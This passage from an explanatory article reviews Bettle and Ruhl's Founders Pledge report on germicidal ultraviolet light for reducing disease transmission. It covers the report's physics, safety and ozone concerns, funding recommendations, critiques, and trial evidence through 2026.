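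The larger grief estimate would affect the comparison between bednets and StrongMinds only in a narrow range of cases. On the view that death is bad because of the good years it takes away, the result depends on the neutral point, the level of life satisfaction at which life is neither good nor bad. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that bednets originally came out ahead if the neutral point was below about 0.8 out of 10. With the larger grief estimate, that threshold would rise to about 1.1.

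In a November 2024 update to its *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023), the Happier Lives Institute reduced its estimate for StrongMinds from 77 to 40 WELLBYs per $1,000. That reduction of 37 WELLBYs is nearly eight times the 4.8 that Bettle's changes would have added to the estimate for bednets. The new StrongMinds figure can't be compared directly with the 2022 figure for bednets, because the institute has revised many of its estimates.

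## The report on germicidal ultraviolet light and pandemics

As far as the record shows, Bettle began working on catastrophic risk with a study of germicidal ultraviolet light, which inactivates viruses and bacteria in indoor air. She and Ruhl published it in late 2023 and called it a "cross-worldview investigation", because her research usually concerned people alive today and his concerned global catastrophes. Flu already kills roughly 389,000 people in an average year, and an engineered virus that spread through the air could kill far more.

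The study was part of a wider biosecurity programme. Founders Pledge had announced the study in advance in *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks*, which launched a long guide for donors. Founders Pledge's full report, *Germicidal Ultraviolet Light and Disease Transmission Reduction*, draws on published research and interviews with scientists and advocates in the field. It doesn't credit individual sections to either author, so its conclusions belong to both.

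### How the light works

Germicidal lamps emit UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 100 to 280 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The light damages a microbe's genetic material, so the microbe can no longer multiply and cause an infection. Conventional lamps emit mainly at 254 nanometres. Some hospitals and schools have used them for decades, but direct exposure can cause painful skin and eye burns that usually last only a few days.

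Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength, about 200 to 235 nanometres, and most lamps now on sale emit at 222. Proteins absorb this light so strongly that very little gets through the dead outer layer of the skin, but microbes are small enough for it to reach their insides.

There are three main ways to install the lamps:

- **Full-room:** the lamps light the whole room, including the people in it. Only far-UVC is suitable while the room is occupied.
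- **Upper-room:** the lamps light a band of air above people's heads, usually at 254 nanometres. The air has to circulate through the band, and the ceiling has to be high enough. Researchers in Bradford, England, planned to install such lamps in ten schools but found only two with suitable rooms.
- **In-duct:** the lamps sit inside ventilation ducts, and portable units work in a similar way. The light can be strong because nobody is exposed to it, but it cleans air only as fast as the fans deliver it.

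Bettle and Ruhl first assumed that full-room lamps were simply better than upper-room ones, because they treat more of the air. They changed their minds partly because doubling the distance from a lamp cuts the light's intensity to a quarter. In a tall hall, far-UVC lamps on the ceiling might do less than powerful conventional lamps mounted just above head height.

Conventional ultraviolet light is cheaper and better understood than far-UVC, but people have to stay out of it. Far-UVC suits rooms with low ceilings and can reach the air between two people who are talking, but it can produce ozone and has a much shorter safety record.

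### Air changes and infections

Engineers compare these systems in equivalent air changes per hour, meaning the amount of ventilation that would remove pathogens equally fast. In a well-mixed room, one air change removes about 63% of airborne pathogens rather than all of them, because the clean air mixes with the old air as it comes in. The next change removes 63% of what is left, and so on. The share left after *n* changes is:

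share left = e^(−n)

After half an hour, 37% of the pathogens remain at 2 air changes an hour (one change in total), and about 0.005% remain at 20 air changes an hour (ten changes in total).

That comparison applies to a single release, such as the air left behind by a sick person who has gone home. If the sick person stays and keeps breathing out pathogens, the concentration settles at a level inversely proportional to the air change rate. Going from 2 to 20 air changes an hour then cuts that level by 90%.

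The same arithmetic explains the best-known result for far-UVC. In 2022, Ewan Eadie and colleagues released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber with 3 air changes an hour. Five far-UVC lamps reduced the live bacteria by 98.4%. To leave only 1.6%, the total rate has to rise to about 3 ÷ 0.016 ≈ 187 changes an hour, so the lamps added the equivalent of about 184. At a weaker setting, the lamps added the equivalent of only 35 changes but still reduced the bacteria by about 92%, so the first 35 provided most of the benefit.

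Infections may fall more slowly than pathogens do. Bettle and Ruhl illustrated this with the Wells-Riley equation, a simple model of infection in a well-mixed room:

P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)

Here *P* is a person's chance of infection, *I* is the number of infectious people, *q* is the rate at which each gives off infectious doses, *p* is the breathing rate, *t* is the time spent in the room and *Q* is the supply of clean air. If people in a room with 2 air changes an hour inhale two infectious doses on average, their chance of infection is 86%. At 20 changes an hour, the average dose falls to 0.2 and the chance of infection to 18%, so a tenfold cut in pathogens produces roughly a fivefold cut in infections. At the higher dose, many people inhale more than enough to infect them, and removing only the excess doesn't protect them.

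In real buildings, air may mix poorly, and people standing close together can infect each other before the light has time to work. Eadie told Bettle and Ruhl that when the source of the bacteria and the collector were two metres apart, with a lamp between them, the reduction was only 56%, and he called that the best case. People also catch infections in places without lamps. In some twentieth-century trials, children left classrooms with germicidal lamps and travelled home together on buses without them.

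Across a whole population, though, even a modest reduction in transmission can make an outbreak shrink. If each case infects 1.2 other people, a 20% cut lowers that number to 0.96. The same cut would not stop an outbreak from growing if each case infected three people, because each would still infect 2.4.

Bettle and Ruhl took their estimate of the population-wide effect from a 2023 report by Gavriel Kleinwaks and colleagues at the advocacy group 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities. The estimate was a possible 30% to 75% reduction in the transmission of respiratory viruses, with a median of 52.5%. In their summary, Bettle and Ruhl attribute this reduction to installing germicidal light in US public buildings, but the passage they quote is about a complete programme of air-quality measures in public spaces. They acknowledged that the estimate also seems to assume that buildings start with no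 such measures. The gain from adding lamps to buildings that already have some ventilation would be smaller.

### The case for "wavelength-agnostic" funding

Bettle and Ruhl thought germicidal light was promising and underfunded, but worried that donors had become too attached to far-UVC. All the grants for germicidal light in Open Philanthropy's database, about $3.4 million, were for far-UVC. They recommended "wavelength-agnostic" funding, for work that would be useful whichever wavelength turned out better. They reasoned that if far-UVC had a 60% chance of being the better buy, donors should still allow for the 40% chance that it wasn't. They therefore favoured real-world comparisons, safety studies and general advocacy over investing in far-UVC lamps or lobbying for far-UVC alone.

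Safety was one reason. Bettle and Ruhl estimated about a 15% chance that health risks would emerge and stop the adoption of full-room far-UVC, though they called the figure subjective. The evidence on skin was reassuring, but most of the evidence on eyes came from rodents. Nobody had followed many people for long, and people with dry eyes or unusually sensitive skin might react differently.

Another concern was indoor air pollution. Light with a wavelength below 242 nanometres can split oxygen molecules, and the loose atoms then form ozone. Ozone irritates the lungs and reacts with vapours from sources such as cleaning products to form other pollutants, including fine particles. Jose-Luis Jimenez, who helped model this chemistry, calculated that putting germicidal lamps in 1% of American indoor spaces might prevent 1,300 COVID deaths a year but cause 200 to 1,100 deaths through particle pollution.

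Bettle and Ruhl objected to Jimenez's assumption that lamps in 1% of spaces would prevent 1% of deaths. Lamps in schools and airports might prevent far more than that, because preventing one infection also prevents those that would have followed from it, while harm from pollution doesn't spread from person to person. This is a good objection to the comparison, but the lamps would still cause pollution.

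Their remaining worry was public reaction. In one North African health system, a single accidental exposure to 254-nanometre light led to all the newly installed lamps being switched off. A bad experience with either wavelength could turn people against both, perhaps for decades, and Bettle and Ruhl thought that avoiding this was worth some delay. Using public forecasts, they estimated the chance of a biological catastrophe by 2100:

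0.38 × (0.14 + 0.28) ≈ 16%

The first figure is the chance that the world's population falls by at least 10% within five years. The others are the chances that a natural pandemic or biotechnology would be the cause. Bettle and Ruhl said the sum assumed that the two causes were independent, but it actually requires that they don't overlap. They expected most of the danger to come later in the century, as biotechnology spreads, so a slower roll-out that lasted could protect more people than a quick one that failed.

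This argument is weaker if the danger comes early. Bettle and Ruhl acknowledged that it might, for example if AI made it easier to engineer pathogens before governments restricted that use. The argument also gives little weight to ordinary illness, although reducing it was half the purpose of the study. Every year of delay means more flu and other infections, even without a catastrophe.

Bettle and Ruhl's top recommendation was to fund advocacy for a large, publicly funded research programme on whether germicidal light reduces infections in real buildings. Small trials often lack statistical power, and people in the treated and untreated groups mix. Governments can afford bigger trials and have suitable sites, such as barracks, submarines and veterans' hospitals. The pair ruled out prisons because prisoners cannot meaningfully consent. They thought paying for studies directly was probably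 among the least effective options, since donors rarely have the expertise to choose between research proposals.

### Objections and the case for far-UVC

A commenter on the EA Forum who worked with 1Day Sooner disagreed with this last point. The commenter argued that far-UVC needs more research than conventional light but may prove easier to install, so research on it could do more to spread germicidal light in general. The market for the lamps is too small to pay for rigorous safety studies, so perhaps nobody will fund them if donors don't. The field is also small enough for donors to find out whose advice to trust. The commenter acknowledged a bias, because 1Day Sooner seeks donations for technical research.

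Bettle and Ruhl accepted that far-UVC needed extra safety research and thought this was compatible with staying neutral between wavelengths. They and the commenter disagreed mainly over whether donors should fund this research or persuade governments to fund it. The commenter was pessimistic about persuading governments, but said the report had changed their mind somewhat.

Another commenter pointed out that Bettle and Ruhl did not give the room size for their cost figures. They had cited an unpublished estimate that one air change costs about $14 with germicidal light and $136 with ventilation. The ratio may still be roughly right, but the figures can't be used to plan a budget without the room size.

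Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, has made a more favourable case for far-UVC. Its research director, Richard Williamson, had commented on a draft of Bettle and Ruhl's report. In *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, published in Works in Progress in March 2025, he repeated his earlier view that far-UVC was "the most promising new candidate for building a pandemic firewall". He cited the 98.4% reduction in Eadie's chamber and said the lamps had stayed within safe exposure limits.

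Bettle and Ruhl had described only the weaker setting, which gave a 92% reduction, as designed to stay within the limit. The two accounts probably rely on different limits. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* that, for 222-nanometre light over eight hours, one international body recommends no more than 23 millijoules per square centimetre, while an American one allows 160 for the eyes and 480 for the skin. How well far-UVC can perform in practice depends heavily on which limit building owners follow.

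Williamson agreed that compelling real-world evidence was missing and gave an economic explanation. No regulator has to approve the lamps, so no trusted body vouches for them, and a manufacturer that paid for a large trial would also be helping its competitors. Blueprint Biosecurity proposed first measuring the doses needed and checking for biological and chemical effects, then running large randomised trials. Its final plan, *Blueprint for Far-UVC* (2025), presents far-UVC as a potentially significant advance, provided this research is done. Blueprint therefore wants much the same evidence as Bettle and Ruhl, but is willing to organise the effort around far-UVC before that evidence arrives.

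### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

Two studies provide some direct evidence on how far-UVC light affects human eyes. In *Interventional human ocular safety experiments for 222‐nm far‐ultraviolet‐C lamp irradiation* (2024), Sugihara, Kaidzu and colleagues exposed five people to doses of up to 75 millijoules per square centimetre, shielding one eye for comparison, and found no clinically significant damage over six months. In *Ocular safety of 222‐nm far‐ultraviolet‐c full‐room germicidal irradiation* (2024), Sugihara and colleagues followed four doctors who worked under far-UVC lamps for 36 months and found no significant changes.

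Both results are encouraging, but the groups were tiny, and each team included an employee of the lamp maker Ushio. Even if 45% of people were prone to some kind of damage, a group of five would show none about one time in twenty. So the doubts about rare reactions, vulnerable people and decades of exposure remain. Görlitz, Justen and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far‐UVC technologies*, called for long trials at high doses to address them.

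The concern about ozone now looks more manageable at low intensities. Hosseini Narouei and colleagues ran far-UVC lamps in a small, poorly ventilated conference room in New York. With one lamp, which the manufacturer considers enough for a room of that size, they reported no significant change in ozone or fine particles. On average, though, ozone in the room rose by nearly 3 parts per billion relative to the lounge outside, which suggests a small effect. With four stronger lamps, ozone was 5 to 10 parts per billion above background.

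This matters for the emergency use that Bettle and Ruhl discussed, in which building managers would turn the lamps up during a severe pandemic, because more light produces more ozone. *The Impact of UVC Light on Indoor Air Chemistry*, a 2025 modelling study, also supports their suspicion that far-UVC pollutes more than conventional 254-nanometre light. In its simulated classrooms, the by-products reached at most 5.3 parts per billion with far-UVC and 0.08 with conventional light.

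The biggest gap in 2023 was evidence on infections. The best trial since then, reported in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025), tested conventional germicidal appliances in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. The researchers divided each home into two zones and alternated six-week periods with the appliances on and off. Residents had 227 respiratory infections in the treated periods and 248 in the untreated ones. After adjustment, the rate was 9% lower with treatment, but the difference was not statistically significant (rate ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.09).

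A second analysis, which the researchers added after the pandemic forced them to extend the trial, showed a significant 12.2% reduction in weekly infections. Two of them emphasised this result in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (Shoubridge and Rogers, 2026). But according to Facilities Dive, the Harvard researcher Michael Klompas said the data so far showed a limited impact. The main analysis deserves more weight because the researchers planned it in advance.

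Bettle and Ruhl had estimated, very roughly, that upper-room systems might cut infections by 35% to 80%. The Australian study's confidence interval excludes any reduction above 23%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the study put no appliances in residents' own rooms, where people could still catch infections. But care homes and offices will often have lamps only in shared areas, so the smaller figure may be more realistic for planning.

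The most striking result for far-UVC is also the least reliable. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 Danish care homes. The rate of infections needing hospital treatment was 88% lower in the one home with lamps only in its common rooms than in the ten homes without lamps. It was 31% lower in the one home that also had lamps in residents' bedrooms, but that difference was not statistically significant.

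More lamps worked less well than fewer, which should not have happened. The researchers had not assigned the homes at random, and each treated group had only one home, so they couldn't separate the effect of the lamps from anything else unusual about that home, such as its daily cleaning of common rooms. One of the researchers worked for the company that made the lamps. They called the results preliminary and recommended a randomised trial.

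Bettle and Ruhl had been waiting for a randomised, placebo-controlled trial of far-UVC lamps in care homes in Nova Scotia, Canada. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly*, AI Analytics' copy of the trial's registry entry, says it ended in May 2025 with 550 participants. The investigators do not appear to have published any results. A larger French trial of germicidal devices has 848 participants in 12 nursing homes. Its protocol, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, scheduled the second and last period to end in April 2026.

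Until those results appear, nobody can say with confidence whether far-UVC prevents more infections than conventional ultraviolet light. That uncertainty was the main reason for staying neutral between wavelengths, and it still supports Bettle and Ruhl's call for large trials.

### Grants after the report

In Founders Pledge's *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell*, Ruhl explained that germicidal light might be a better bet than a vaccine for one known virus, because it works against many pathogens, including unknown ones. He mentioned the report he had written with "my colleague Rosie" and said this kind of thinking would guide the GCR Fund's grants.

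The same post lists a $150,000 grant to Blueprint Biosecurity but does not attribute it to the ultraviolet report or name the fund that paid for it. Founders Pledge had already made the grant when Ruhl was still calling the report their latest, so it may have decided on the grant before the report. No grant from the GCR Fund is known to cite the report.
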